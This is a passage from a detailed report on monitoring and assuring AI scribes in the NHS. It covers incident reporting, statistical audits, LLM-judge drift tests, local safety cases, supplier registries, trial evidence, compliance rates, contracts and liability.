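Suppose first that the ward doctor notices the error, changes "stopped" to "paused until the scan" and saves the summary. The patient is safe, and the doctor has no obvious reason to fill in a form. But the manufacturer does not learn that its tool confuses a pause with a stop, and the next doctor may miss the same mistake. Unreported corrections are probably the most common way evidence of errors is lost, because reviewers are there to correct drafts. Device law covers errors that might have led to serious harm, so it arguably covers some of these near misses, but the manufacturer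 can't report errors it doesn't know about. Measuring how much text doctors change would detect the correction, but might rank it below a harmless rewrite of a paragraph.

If the ward doctor misses the error, the summary goes to the GP, and a report could take several routes.

| Route | Who uses it | How the error can get lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local incident system | Staff at the hospital or practice | The entry reads "anticoagulant not restarted" and does not mention the software |
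| Learn from Patient Safety Events, the national NHS service for recording incidents | Local systems feed it, and staff can also record directly | Analysts searching for AI errors do not find an entry that names no product |
| Yellow Card, the MHRA's reporting scheme | Clinicians and patients | The person does not know that the scheme covers AI, or the product is not a device |
| The manufacturer | Usually the hospital that bought the tool | The GP who found the error does not know which product wrote the summary |

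The GP is best placed to discover the error, but works for a different organisation, has no contract with the manufacturer and may not know that software drafted the summary. The GP can phone the ward, which issues a corrected version, but the error may not be reported any further.

If the report reaches the manufacturer of a medical device, the manufacturer has to investigate and decide whether the incident was serious. It reports serious incidents to the MHRA through the Manufacturer's Online Reporting Environment (MORE). A Yellow Card about a non-device product could alert the MHRA that the product does more than its maker claims, but the MHRA regards non-device products as outside its remit.

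The MHRA discussed these routes at an AI Airlock workshop on 4 March 2025, where it said it had received few incident reports about AI devices. According to its account, this may be because the devices are working well, people don't know what to report or how, or effective monitoring is too difficult. Participants also suggested that manufacturers might see a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and that few clinicians know they can use Yellow Card for AI. Some participants had heard of errors in the NHS, so the low numbers are weak evidence that the devices are safe.

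Incident reports are a weak signal of a rising error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool writes 100 seriously wrong summaries a month. Ward doctors correct 60 of them without reporting the errors. GPs notice ten of the other 40 and report two, and one of those reports names the software, so the manufacturer can expect one report a month. If the error rate doubles, the manufacturer can expect two, but two or more reports would arrive by chance in about 26% of months at the original error rate. Only four or more in a month would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so the error rate would have to quadruple before a typical month gave a clear signal. Adding up several months of reports would help, but patients would be exposed to the errors in the meantime.

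The MHRA recognises a related problem in its programme report. Surveillance rules are designed for discrete, detectable changes in performance, and incidents usually trigger action. Some AI systems, however, may change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe. A team has to measure errors directly to find such changes.

### Auditing a sample and charting the results

The most direct method is to check a random sample of all the notes that clinicians have accepted each week. A second clinician compares each sampled note with the recording or source documents, and the team calculates the proportion with a major error. The sample has to be random because notes that users complain about can show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

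The weekly figure will go up and down even if nothing has changed. A statistical process control chart, a method from factory quality control, helps to separate this ordinary variation from a real change. The team first works out the average error rate $\bar{p}$ over a stable period. For a weekly sample of $n$ notes, it then draws limits at

$$\bar{p} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$$

A result outside the limits is a signal to investigate.

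In the following illustrative example, a hospital audits 200 notes a week and has found a major error in an average of eight, or 4%. The upper limit is

$$0.04 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{200}} \approx 0.082$$

or just over 16 notes, so 17 or more would be a signal. The lower limit falls below zero, which means that no single week could show an improvement. From week 5, the true error rate rises to 6%.

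| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with a major error | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 15 |

No week reaches 17, even though errors have become 50% more common. Many teams therefore add a second rule that treats eight results in a row on the same side of the average as a signal. If nothing had changed, the chance of such a run above the average in any given eight weeks would be less than 0.4%. Here the run is complete in week 12. By then, a hospital producing 200,000 notes a year would have accepted about 600 more notes with a major error than at the old rate.

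Larger samples would find the change sooner but cost more. Asgari and colleagues paid each of two doctors £5 per note, and at that rate even this audit would cost about £2,000 a week. A general practice that checked 20 notes a week would have an upper limit of 17%, so the first rule would give a signal only if at least four notes in one week were bad. Small practices should probably pool their audits, as long as they use the same version of the product.

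A chart is more informative than a fixed pass mark. Participants in another Airlock workshop considered Octopath, software that finds dividing cells on slides of cancer tissue. It met its target of detecting more than 90% of these cells, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed. The MHRA reports that the participants thought this instability might matter more clinically than the target. A team that suspects its product works less well for one group of patients needs a separate chart for that group, with enough notes to make it useful.

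### The Safe Summarisation drift test

Having a second language model score the notes is much cheaper than paying clinicians to read them. The second model can score every summary instead of a sample, and the team charts the scores. NHS England cites research in which an automated judge matched human ratings about 82% of the time.

NHS England tried this method with Safe Summarisation. The team ran the tool on four weeks of synthetic notes and added patients with a new disease, "disease X", in the last two weeks. The team expected the scores on the control chart to shift. It would then give the tool background information about the disease and check that the scores recovered.

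The scores did not reveal the new disease. NHS England's case study for the MHRA gives two possible explanations. The summarising model may have inferred enough from the surrounding text, such as the symptoms and the position of the name in a sentence, to write a reasonable summary. It is also possible that neither the summarising model nor the judge had learned about the disease, so both processed the notes in the same way and the judge missed any problem.

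If the first explanation is right, the summaries were still good and the chart had little to detect. If the second is right, the summaries may have left out something important without losing any marks. Clinicians could have found out which was right by reading the disease X summaries, but the case study does not report such a review.

NHS England's method of scoring completeness could miss an omission if the summarising model and the judge had the same gap in knowledge. The judge had no list of essential facts, so it had to infer from the notes which points a good summary should include. Suppose a faint rash is the first sign of danger in disease X. A summarising model that has not learned this may leave out the rash as a minor detail. If the judge has not learned it either, it will leave the rash off its list of required points, and the summary can still score 100%.

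NHS England then made the change easier to detect by removing the symptoms, presenting complaints and other context from the notes of patients with disease X, leaving only direct references to the disease. Average completeness scores fell. The team acknowledges that this was a forced and extreme example, and that scores fell because the model had less information. It is therefore doubtful that the second test detected a new disease. A word count would also have shown that something was missing from the notes.

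The case study reports that scores returned to their baseline after the team added information about the disease, but describes this as mostly a demonstration in principle. The project team's account for the AI and Digital Regulations Service is more positive, presenting surveillance and change plans as "an effective combined mechanism" for managing changes. The drift test supports this claim only for problems that show up in the scores.

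### Why a second model is not an independent check

As with clinician review, the number of undetected errors depends on the judge's catch rate. Suppose that 5% of summaries contain an error and that the judge misses 10% of errors in tests on familiar diseases. An undetected error would remain in 0.5% of summaries. With a disease unfamiliar to both models, the judge might miss 80% of errors, which would raise the figure to 4%. The team would still believe the figure was 0.5%, because it had measured the catch rate on familiar diseases.

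Using a judge from a different supplier should reduce some shared errors, such as a bias towards the same writing style. It may not help with a disease that appeared after both suppliers trained their models. Giving the judge up-to-date clinical guidance would help more, if somebody knows which guidance it needs. The sample that clinicians check should include summaries with high scores, because a team that reads only the summaries the judge has flagged can't find the errors it misses.

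The MHRA concludes that using a language model as a judge is not enough assurance on its own. That seems right, but NHS England found such a judge good at monitoring whether the tool kept to its guardrails. It was less good at detecting subtle drift, for which NHS England considers input monitoring and fast feedback from users more effective.

### Monitoring inputs and collecting feedback

In input monitoring, the team checks only what goes into the model. Software records simple features of each request, such as its length, the type of note, the clinical specialty and any words that have not appeared before. The team compares each week's records with a baseline and investigates large differences. The check for new words would probably have caught disease X on its first day, because software can detect an unfamiliar word without interpreting it.

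Tortus AI has built one such measure, using a language model to assign 53,681 live consultations to 25 clinical specialties over seven days. The mix depends on the day, since a heart clinic may run only early in the week and emergency care makes up more of the work at weekends. A team therefore has to compare each day with the same day in other weeks, or normal weekend changes will trigger false alarms. A genuine change in the inputs is a reason to check the notes, but it does not show that they have got worse.

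User feedback can reveal some of the errors that clinicians would otherwise correct without reporting. In the anticoagulant case, the tool could show a "clinically wrong" button next to the edited sentence. One click would send the draft, the correction and the version numbers of the model and prompt to the safety officer, who could look for similar cases. Reporting has to be that quick because a doctor who has already fixed the error gains nothing from reporting it.

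A fall in reports, like a fall in edits, may mean that there are fewer problems or that people are checking less. Participants in the February workshop suggested treating a decline in feedback as a possible sign of weaker review, but warned that many other things affect how clinicians behave.

### The Newton's Tree project

Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI products in hospitals, tested a more automated approach in the Airlock's pilot phase. Its dashboard, FAMOS, follows three measures in real time:

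- the quality of the data going into the AI
- the AI's outputs, to detect drift
- how often staff agree with the AI, because rising agreement may be a sign of automation bias

A hospital can examine individual cases on the dashboard, while manufacturers and oversight bodies see only anonymised trends.

The company tried FAMOS at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde on AI products that read chest X-rays. It planned to include about 3,000 patients. The MHRA's pilot report gives interim results and mentions 180 reviewed reports.

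Data reached the dashboard with little delay. The Glasgow images contained twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, and formed four distinct clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. This is useful to a manufacturer because an AI tool tested on one hospital's images may perform differently on another's.

The finding about staff is less certain. Four people at each site read X-rays with the AI's suggestions. Over time, agreement with the AI rose in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of them worked at night or early in the morning. The Leeds readers were one trainee and three radiographers with more than ten years' experience each, and all four worked office hours. Inexperience and tiredness could both make people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

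The pilot report's summary states that the project "identified a pattern of over-reliance". The case study suggests only a possible susceptibility to automation bias and notes that a single reader could have caused the trend. Agreement with the AI also does not show whether the AI was right. If it was usually correct, trainees who agreed with it more often may have been learning from it.

Only part of this method carries over to a scribe. An X-ray product gives a limited set of answers, such as whether a particular disease is present, which can be compared with a radiologist's. A clinician using a scribe does not write a second note for comparison, so the nearest equivalent to disagreement is an edit, which is hard to interpret for the reasons described earlier. Monitoring input quality, such as the level of background noise in the audio, should carry over more easily.

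### Deciding when to act

The March 2025 workshop used FAMOS as its example, and much of the discussion was about what should happen when a measure changes. Participants described manufacturers' existing surveillance as limited and mostly reactive. One proposal was to set a benchmark and have the manufacturer investigate any significant deviation, such as 5%.

That figure needs to be defined as either a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. In the audit example, a 5% relative rise would take the error rate from 4% to 4.2%, far too small a change to detect from 200 notes a week. A rise of five percentage points would take it to 9%, which is detectable but would allow a lot of harm before anyone had to act.

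Participants also suggested having two thresholds, a lower one for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. This seems a sensible way to use a control chart. A run of eight high results could prompt a larger audit, and a single result above the limit could lead the hospital to suspend the tool while it investigates. The higher threshold has to leave enough time to prevent harm. But thresholds that are too low may lead manufacturers to update a model constantly, which some participants thought could make drift worse.

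Dashboard alerts don't show whether an error has occurred, so someone still has to investigate each one, and workshop participants did not settle who should. Manufacturers are ultimately responsible for surveillance of their devices, but many risks appear only in a particular hospital, and manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage. Participants were interested in a standard contract under which manufacturers would involve hospitals in evaluating a product on site. They also thought clinical managers could handle some alerts locally, such as those for a change in how often staff agree with the AI.

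It was also unclear which alerts should count as reportable incidents. The MHRA notes in its report that the new regulations treat erroneous results from diagnostic devices as reportable, and some participants feared this would generate too many reports. The MHRA responds that the volume of reports does not excuse anyone from the legal duty, and that it can agree special arrangements with manufacturers that have many to make. A summarising tool is not a diagnostic device, so its maker has to judge whether each error could have caused serious harm. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the third phase of the programme will focus on surveillance and oversight throughout a device's life.

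### When the evidence has gone

Audits and investigations need the original material, but the manufacturer often has to delete it to protect privacy. TORTUS does not routinely store audio, transcripts or notes from live consultations. When its automated measures score a note below the expected quality, the product can send the note and transcript to a facility called Secure Reports, where a designated clinical administrator can review them. TORTUS deletes them as soon as the administrator has finished, or after 14 days at most.

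This protects patients' privacy, because consultations include some of the most private things people tell anyone, and a company can't leak a recording it no longer has. Data protection law also allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. However, the law does not set a 14-day limit, and checking safety could justify keeping some material for longer.

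Suppose a patient reads a clinic letter three weeks after the appointment and finds a drug that nobody mentioned. If the transcript no longer exists, the manufacturer can't tell whether the speech software transcribed a word wrongly, the model invented the drug or the doctor added it by hand. The manufacturer may have to keep its surveillance records for ten years, but here they would contain little more than the patient's complaint. Participants in a workshop on TORTUS saw the audio as the legal "ground truth" and thought companies might need to store it in future.

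Another difficulty is that Secure Reports receives notes that the software has scored badly, so nobody reviews a wrong note with a high score. For a random audit, the product would have to choose notes when it creates them and keep their transcripts until a clinician had read them. The audit would also have to run continuously, because a hospital that waited for an annual review would have no transcripts to compare the notes with.

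Tortus AI's shadow system partly avoids the problem by calculating scores on live consultations without storing them. This works for questions the company thought of in advance. If it discovered in November that its scribe had been dropping the word "not", it could not go back and count how often this had happened in September. Keeping each note's scores, model version and prompt version, without the patient's words, would at least show when performance changed. To find out what went wrong, someone would still need a sample of the original consultations.

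## What hospitals and practices do when they deploy a language model

DCB0160 requires each hospital or practice to write its own hazard log and safety case, however good the manufacturer's are. This is because a manufacturer can test a scribe on thousands of consultations and still know little about how it will perform with a particular hospital's accents, noisy rooms and hurried doctors. Version 3 of NHS England's guidance describes how to write these documents for scribes.

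### From the supplier's safety case to a local one

The organisation first assigns a clinical safety officer and obtains the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report. NHS England also tells buyers to ask about the product's error and omission rates, validated by the kind of clinicians who will use it, and about how the supplier handles serious incidents. It lists many further questions about how the product works, such as whether users can see and correct the transcript. The answers affect the hazard log. For example, if the transcript is no longer available when the doctor reads the note, the hospital can't list checking the note against it as a control.

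The safety officer then writes the local hazard log, the safety case and a monitoring plan, and the organisation completes a data protection impact assessment. The local log should include hazards that arise from the hospital's own systems. For example, if a scribe has no link to the patient record, clinicians have to copy and paste each note into it, and eventually somebody will paste one into the wrong patient's record. This is partly why NHS England calls integration with the record essential.

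Training covers the duty to review every output, where to place the microphone and what to say aloud, because the scribe can't record what a doctor finds during a silent examination. NHS England expects organisations to plan to retrain staff when the product changes.

Organisations may run a pilot for up to four months, after consulting their integrated care board (ICB), the body that plans and funds NHS services in an area. The supplier has to meet the same requirements during a pilot as afterwards. Four months is long enough to measure common errors, but not rare ones. A hospital that audited 200 notes a week, as in the earlier example, would have about 3,400 by the end, enough to estimate a 4% error rate to within 0.7 percentage points. But by the rule of three, even finding no errors in 3,400 notes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.09%, or about 176 bad notes a year in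 a hospital that produces 200,000. A pilot can also miss problems that appear later, because staff probably check the notes more carefully than they will a year later, and the supplier might not update the model until the pilot is over.

Once the product is in use, the hospital should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and compare its results with the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer reports major errors in 2% of notes and the hospital finds them in 6%, the product may perform worse on the hospital's patients, or the two teams may count errors differently. The hospital can tell which only if it knows how the manufacturer counts errors.

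General practices have the same duties as hospitals but far fewer staff. Chueng, in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, gives practices a ten-step checklist that starts with appointing a lead and having that person trained as a clinical safety officer. SSLMCs considers it unrealistic for every practice to have its own officer and suggests that each integrated care board (ICB) fund and train a GP to do the work for practices. Practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. Many ICBs were not yet able to help when SSLMCs wrote its advice.

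Some clinicians skip the process altogether. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that NHS England's June 2025 letter about non-compliant scribes showed that many clinicians did not know legal obligations applied to digital tools. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England now advises staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it.

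### What the supplier registry checks

The national registry of scribe suppliers opened in January 2026. England's national chief clinical information officer called it a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of scribes, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers. These included all 19 original suppliers named in HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) except Optum, which owns the GP record system EMIS. The additions include Anima, apparently the company whose Annie tool wrote the false diabetes diagnosis.

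To join, a supplier submits a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, the NHS's standard checklist for digital products, which includes DCB0129. It also submits evidence of benefit in the NHS, a form on integration with patient records, and a document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias. The supplier records a demonstration video of up to three minutes for each capability. An authorised officer of the company signs a declaration about what the product can do.

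A procurement hub working for NHS England then reviews the application for completeness, normally within two weeks, and gives feedback on the videos. The published process does not include running the product on a common set of recordings, repeating the supplier's accuracy tests or judging whether the safety case is convincing. The videos are weak evidence of reliability because suppliers make them and can choose consultations that went well. Suppliers are also responsible for updating their own entries.

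The registry saves work because a hospital can compare the documents of 30 suppliers without contacting each one. But NHS England leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation, and a busy practice could easily mistake the registry for a list of approved products. NHS England's guidance makes this mistake more likely by calling it an "accepted list of suppliers".

The entry requirements are also confusing. On 29 July 2026, the day the MHRA put summarising scribes outside device law, NHS England removed evidence of Class I registration and post-market surveillance from its list of what suppliers must demonstrate. But the description at the top of the same notice still says that suppliers must hold Class I accreditation, a condition that a summary-only scribe can't properly meet.

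### The London scribe trial

The fullest public account of a deployment is Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The children's hospital tested TORTUS in four phases, modelled on drug trials, so that it would expose more patients to the tool only after earlier phases had gone well.

| Phase | Setting | Scale | Quality of the documents |
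| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Test environment | No patients | Not the aim of this phase |
| 2 | Simulated clinic with actors | 8 clinicians, 48 consultations | Notes rated good or very good rose from 43% to 100%, and letters from 29% to 70% |
| 3 | Live clinics at Great Ormond Street | 11 clinicians, 98 families | No consistent improvement; raters often disagreed |
| 4 | Eight NHS organisations in London | 192 clinicians, 17,452 consultations and other encounters | Surveys and interviews instead of the earlier quality scores |

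The fourth phase ran from May 2024 to April 2025 in hospitals, a general practice, a mental health service and the ambulance service. The project team spent significant time completing information governance and IT checks at every site before clinicians could start. Clinicians had to review and approve each document. Training was compulsory at the five core sites, where observers timed consultations, but some clinicians elsewhere had no formal training.

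Tortus AI kept improving the product during the trial. Each site received the latest version and kept it until its part of the trial ended. This is a good safety measure, and it kept updates from affecting the comparison at any one site, but the combined results come from several versions. A hospital copying this method should also ask the supplier to keep the foundation model on one version, because locking the scribe's own features may not stop the model from changing.

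The trial mainly measured time. At the core sites, the median share of a consultation that clinicians spent talking to, listening to or examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. This is a 23.5% increase in the share, which NHS England describes as an increase in "direct patient interaction time". Appointments were also 8.2% shorter, so the minutes of direct care probably rose by about 13%. That is still a substantial benefit, although the trial was not randomised and the clinicians knew they were being timed.

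There is much less evidence on whether the notes were accurate. The team stopped scoring documents after the third phase because the scoring took too long and the raters disagreed. The ambulance service compared documentation scores for telephone assessments, which averaged 98.5% with the scribe and 98.2% without it, a difference too small to show much.

In surveys and interviews, clinicians reported hallucinations, omissions and symptoms attributed to the wrong source, and often complained that the scribe failed to record negatives such as "no weight loss". One emergency clinician said that it would "just pluck a number" for how often a child had vomited. Another clinician feared that busy colleagues would paste in the text and miss mistakes. Microphones also cut out, leaving gaps in the transcript, and the application sometimes logged out and deleted a recording halfway through. However,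 some clinicians found that the scribe recorded details they had forgotten.

The hospital's executive summary lists improved satisfaction with "documentation accuracy" among the benefits, but among the 122 clinicians who answered the survey both before and after, satisfaction with the accuracy, completeness and relevance of notes did not change significantly. They were happier with the time and effort that checking took, though the reason is unclear, as with a fall in edits.

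An audit could have settled more of this at modest cost. Checking 400 random notes against transcripts would have cost about £4,000 at the £10 per note that Asgari and colleagues paid their two doctors, plus a senior clinician's time. If 4% of notes had a major error, the audit would have measured that rate to within about two percentage points. The raters agreed poorly when scoring how well documents were written, but counting unsupported statements is a narrower task, so their disagreement is not a strong objection. The team would have needed patients' consent to keep some transcripts.

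Great Ormond Street Hospital has extended its use of ambient voice technology (AI scribes) across its outpatient clinics, according to the hospital's *8 years of advancing care through data and innovation*. For the next large evaluation, *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026) plan to study four NHS trusts and publish in February 2027. Their main outcome is the time clinicians spend on documentation. They will check how complete the records are, but not whether what the scribes write is clinically accurate. Meanwhile, NHS England's planning framework directs organisations to deploy scribes "at pace".

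### How many organisations hold the documents

Great Ormond Street had a dedicated innovation team for its trial. Most deployments have no such team, and the evidence on ordinary compliance is poor. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and ICBs in England in February and March 2025, asking how many digital health technologies each organisation used and how many had safety case reports under DCB0129 and DCB0160. By June, 204 had replied.

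| Documents held | Share of deployments | Deployments with usable data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both safety case reports | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| DCB0129 only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| DCB0160 only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares total slightly more than 100% because different organisations answered different questions. Each row counts deployments, so a product in use at 50 trusts counts 50 times. This is the right unit for DCB0160 because every trust has to assess its own use.

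Thirteen organisations, or 6.4% of those that replied, had both documents for every technology they used. Only 147 gave enough information to work this out, so the fairer figure is arguably 8.8%, the share of those 147. The 13 used up to 50 technologies each, so full compliance is possible even for an organisation with a fairly long list. Sixteen organisations had no technology with both documents.

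These figures cover all digital products, from old record systems to new apps, without separating out AI. The requests went out before NHS England published its first scribe guidance in April 2025. The figures for scribes may be better than average, because NHS England has publicly asked for their paperwork, or worse, because clinicians can start using one without telling anybody.

The 70% figure measures missing documents, not unsafe products. One organisation replied that suppliers should provide the DCB0129 report by default but that it did not record whether they had, so some of its products surely have a safety case that nobody filed. Having a document also doesn't show that anyone did the work well, and Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases that organisations had copied from elsewhere without adapting them.

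Organisations also disagreed about what to count. One trust reported three technologies and another 1,115, and one said only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) were covered. A trust that kept a thorough list could therefore look worse than one that ignored most of its software. This may help explain why the average organisation had fully assured 34.7% of its technologies, twice the share across all deployments combined.

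Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that two of the researchers are the head of safety and the founder of Curistica. They therefore have a professional interest in clinical safety work, but the numbers come from the NHS organisations' own replies. The exact percentage is uncertain, but compliance could only be good if the count were very wrong.

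### Why compliance is low

The same researchers published a follow-up in BMJ Innovations in August 2026. According to BMJ Group, they analysed the free-text comments in the original replies and added unpublished data on clinical safety officers' hours. By then, 211 organisations had replied, and 163 of them had given figures for hours.

The researchers found four causes that reinforced one another: staff understood the standards poorly, governance and oversight were immature, assurance processes did not work well, and organisations treated the safety officer's role as an extra duty for someone with another job. The comments came from replies to information requests, so the researchers could not ask follow-up questions as they would have in interviews. The comments show which problems organisations mentioned, but they are weak evidence of how much each one matters.

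Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and ICBs had 0.4. Comments suggested that even these figures overstated the time available. Trusts in the first study reported an average of 107 technologies each, so one full-time officer would cover about 82. With 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days a year for each technology, including incidents, updates and new purchases. Reading a supplier's safety case properly could take most of that time, before any local audit of a language model's notes.

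Both studies left out general practice and social care, where many scribes are in use. No central body monitors compliance with the two standards, though Care Quality Commission inspectors may check whether staff have been trained and whether an organisation has a process for reporting incidents with new technology. Proposals for one body to assess each product for the whole NHS come partly from this shortage of people.

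### A safety case for a model the hospital cannot inspect

Hospitals and practices that deploy a language model often lack the information they need for its safety case, and hiring more safety officers would not solve that problem. A hospital can test for itself whether prescribing software blocks an excessive dose. To assess an AI scribe, it needs error rates, and the supplier's rates may not apply to the hospital's own templates and patients.

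The table gives some questions that a local hazard log for a scribe has to answer. The answers in the other columns are illustrative.

| Question | What the supplier may provide | What the hospital can do itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does the note omit an allergy? | A rate from its own test consultations | Audit a random sample of local notes |
| Does the scribe work for patients with aphasia or a strong accent? | Results by group, if the test set had enough such patients | Oversample these patients in the pilot |
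| Which model wrote the note, and when will it change? | A version number and an update schedule, if the contract requires them | Very little |
| Do clinicians catch the errors? | Results from other sites | Have a second clinician check accepted notes |

The hospital can measure errors without seeing inside the model, so closing the first two gaps mostly takes time and money. The update schedule is harder to deal with, because an unannounced model change makes the hospital's last audit out of date while the safety officer has no reason to reopen the log.

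Suppliers have reason to withhold their prompts, which may take months to develop and which a competitor could copy in minutes. A hospital may not need the prompt itself, but it does need to know that the prompt has changed and to see how the old and new versions performed on the same tests.

A safety officer who can't get this information should record the uncertainty instead of copying the supplier's residual rating. For example, the officer could write in the log that the supplier rates the omission of an allergy at 2, that the hospital has not seen the test results, and that the local rating stays at 3 until the pilot audit is complete.

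### What the contract should secure

A contract is the hospital's main way of getting the missing information. The July 2026 letter from NHS England and the MHRA asks boards to make sure that contracts give them rights to monitor and address performance, audit compliance, manage changes in functionality and deal with emerging risks. These rights should last throughout the contract, "including at AI model update milestones". The letter does not offer model clauses. For a scribe, useful terms might look like this:

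| Right in the letter | Possible term |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor and address performance | The supplier keeps a random sample of transcripts until the hospital's auditor has read them, and corrects serious faults by a deadline |
| Audit compliance | The safety officer can read the full hazard log and test reports |
| Manage changes in functionality | New features stay switched off until the hospital approves them |
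| Address risks at model updates | The supplier gives 60 days' notice, shares results for both versions on the same test set, and lets the hospital suspend use without penalty |

A supplier can promise 60 days' notice only if it controls when the model changes, so this term effectively requires it to pin the version. It may also have trouble keeping one hospital on an older version while others upgrade, although the London trial shows that a supplier can run different versions at different sites. A large trust or an ICB buying for many practices can probably negotiate such terms, but a single practice that signs up online will usually have to accept the supplier's.

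The guidance also recommends agreed service levels, such as 99.9% availability, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. Availability is easy to measure and write into a contract, but a scribe that is always available can still omit allergies, so the contract also needs a measure of errors.

### Who is liable when a note is wrong

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a clinic letter, the hospital doctor signs it, and a GP who relies on it prescribes penicillin. The patient has a severe reaction and brings a claim. NHS England describes liability for AI in the NHS as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law, so it is uncertain how a court would divide the blame.

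NHS England explains that a trust or primary care provider has a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible to the patient even when it gives work to a supplier. If nobody can establish that another party is liable, or the supplier lacks enough insurance, the claim may fall on the trust. The trust can still take legal action against the supplier, but how much it recovers will depend heavily on the contract.

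The patient would normally still have to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which a language model makes difficult. A doctor who read the letter carefully but overlooked the omission is less obviously at fault than one who signed it without reading it, given that the clinicians tested by Bedi and colleagues missed about half of omissions without help. The supplier could reply that it had disclosed its error rate and told users to check every note. The patient's lawyer might then ask why the hospital relied on a check that it had reason to think would often fail.

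The hazard log could become important evidence in a legal claim. A log that records the error rate, the likely catch rate and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk would help the hospital show that it took reasonable care. Having no log would probably weaken its case. Oskrochi and colleagues, who are safety researchers, think claimants could use non-compliance with the DCB standards as evidence of recklessness, but no court has confirmed this for a scribe.

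Customising a product makes it harder to assign blame for errors. NHS England advises that contracts should cover customisation, for instance when an organisation writes its own templates. In the London trial, clinicians built personal templates, and some blamed the templates for poor results. If a hospital's template asked for a very short letter and the letter left something out, the supplier could argue that the template caused the omission.

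NHS England recommends designing AI processes so that people can trace what happened, which would help settle such arguments. But claims often arrive years after treatment, when the transcript will usually be gone. The hospital should at least keep the draft, the signed version, the template and the model's version number. These would show whether the doctor deleted the allergy or the scribe never included it, but not whether the patient had mentioned it.

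## Proposals for continuous assurance

A hospital's safety case may be out of date within months. The supplier may have updated the foundation model, clinicians may have started to check its output less carefully, and nobody may have measured an error rate since the pilot. Four proposals would keep evidence coming in for as long as the product is in use, but not all of them would apply to a scribe that only summarises, because it is not a medical device.

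| Proposal | Who is behind it | Stage in December 2026 | Does it reach products that are not devices? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revise DCB0129 and DCB0160 | NHS England | Consultation closed in September | Yes, in England |
| Regulate AI devices throughout their use | The National Commission | The government has accepted the recommendations | Mostly not |
| Tie each safety claim to live evidence | Safety researchers, including one at the University of York | Any manufacturer or hospital can start | Yes, if the organisation chooses |
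| Assess products centrally and manage risks locally | Oskrochi and colleagues | Proposal only | Yes, if an NHS body does the assessing |

### The review of DCB0129 and DCB0160

NHS England began its review with 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts, held between January and July 2025. According to NHS England, every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and the groups found no other standard that could replace them. They called AI governance a critical gap, asked for stronger monitoring after go-live and considered current ways of securing compliance insufficient. They also widely supported tiered requirements, similar to medical device classes.

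The public consultation, which ran from June to September 2026, covered these findings unevenly. NHS England divided its 41 questions into three parts, on the respondent, the specifications and the implementation guidance, and said that changes to the specifications would probably come from the answers to the second part. The only question devoted to AI, on whether the guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology, is in the third part, where answers were optional.

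The result could be new advice on AI but no new requirements. Suppose NHS England wanted every hazard log to state a model's error rate, the unit of counting and the version tested. A requirement in the specification would bind suppliers once the amended section 250 applied, but they could ignore it much more easily if it appeared only in the guidance.

One question asked respondents what was missing from the specifications, so they could still propose a requirement for AI. However, NHS England said it would treat a blank answer to that question as satisfaction with the current wording, which favours keeping the text unchanged.

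None of the questions is about monitoring a product's clinical performance after go-live, even though the focus groups had asked for more of it. The closest is whether the standards cover all phases of a product's life. No question mentions foundation models or their suppliers, although one is about integration with third-party systems.

NHS England asked directly about tiers, such as a smaller set of requirements for lower-risk products. The focus groups had also wanted stricter requirements for high-risk areas. For language models, the effect would depend on how NHS England assigned the tiers. A summarising scribe would probably be placed in the lowest tier based on its intended purpose, but it could be placed much higher based on the worst likely harm and the number of patients, since one missed allergy can kill and a large hospital may produce 200,000 notes a year.

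Another question is whether the two standards should apply to medical devices at all. Exempting devices would spare manufacturers some duplicate paperwork, but hospitals would no longer have to write their own safety case for a device unless NHS England replaced that duty. For a language model, the reduced paperwork would not justify losing the hospital's safety case, because the model's error rate depends so much on local patients and templates.

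The review could ease the shortage of clinical safety officers. NHS England asked whether experienced people without professional registration should be able to take the role, and whether officers need protected time. Opening the role to them would add officers fairly quickly, though someone without clinical training may be less able to judge whether an omission matters.

NHS England has promised a report on the responses and its proposed approach. It expects to make some changes to guidance and templates quickly, while others will take longer. The government is also merging NHS England into the Department of Health and Social Care. The legal power to revise the standards should survive, because section 250 also lets the Secretary of State publish information standards. A greater risk is that the team that maintains the guidance and trains safety officers will lose staff or priority during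 the merger.

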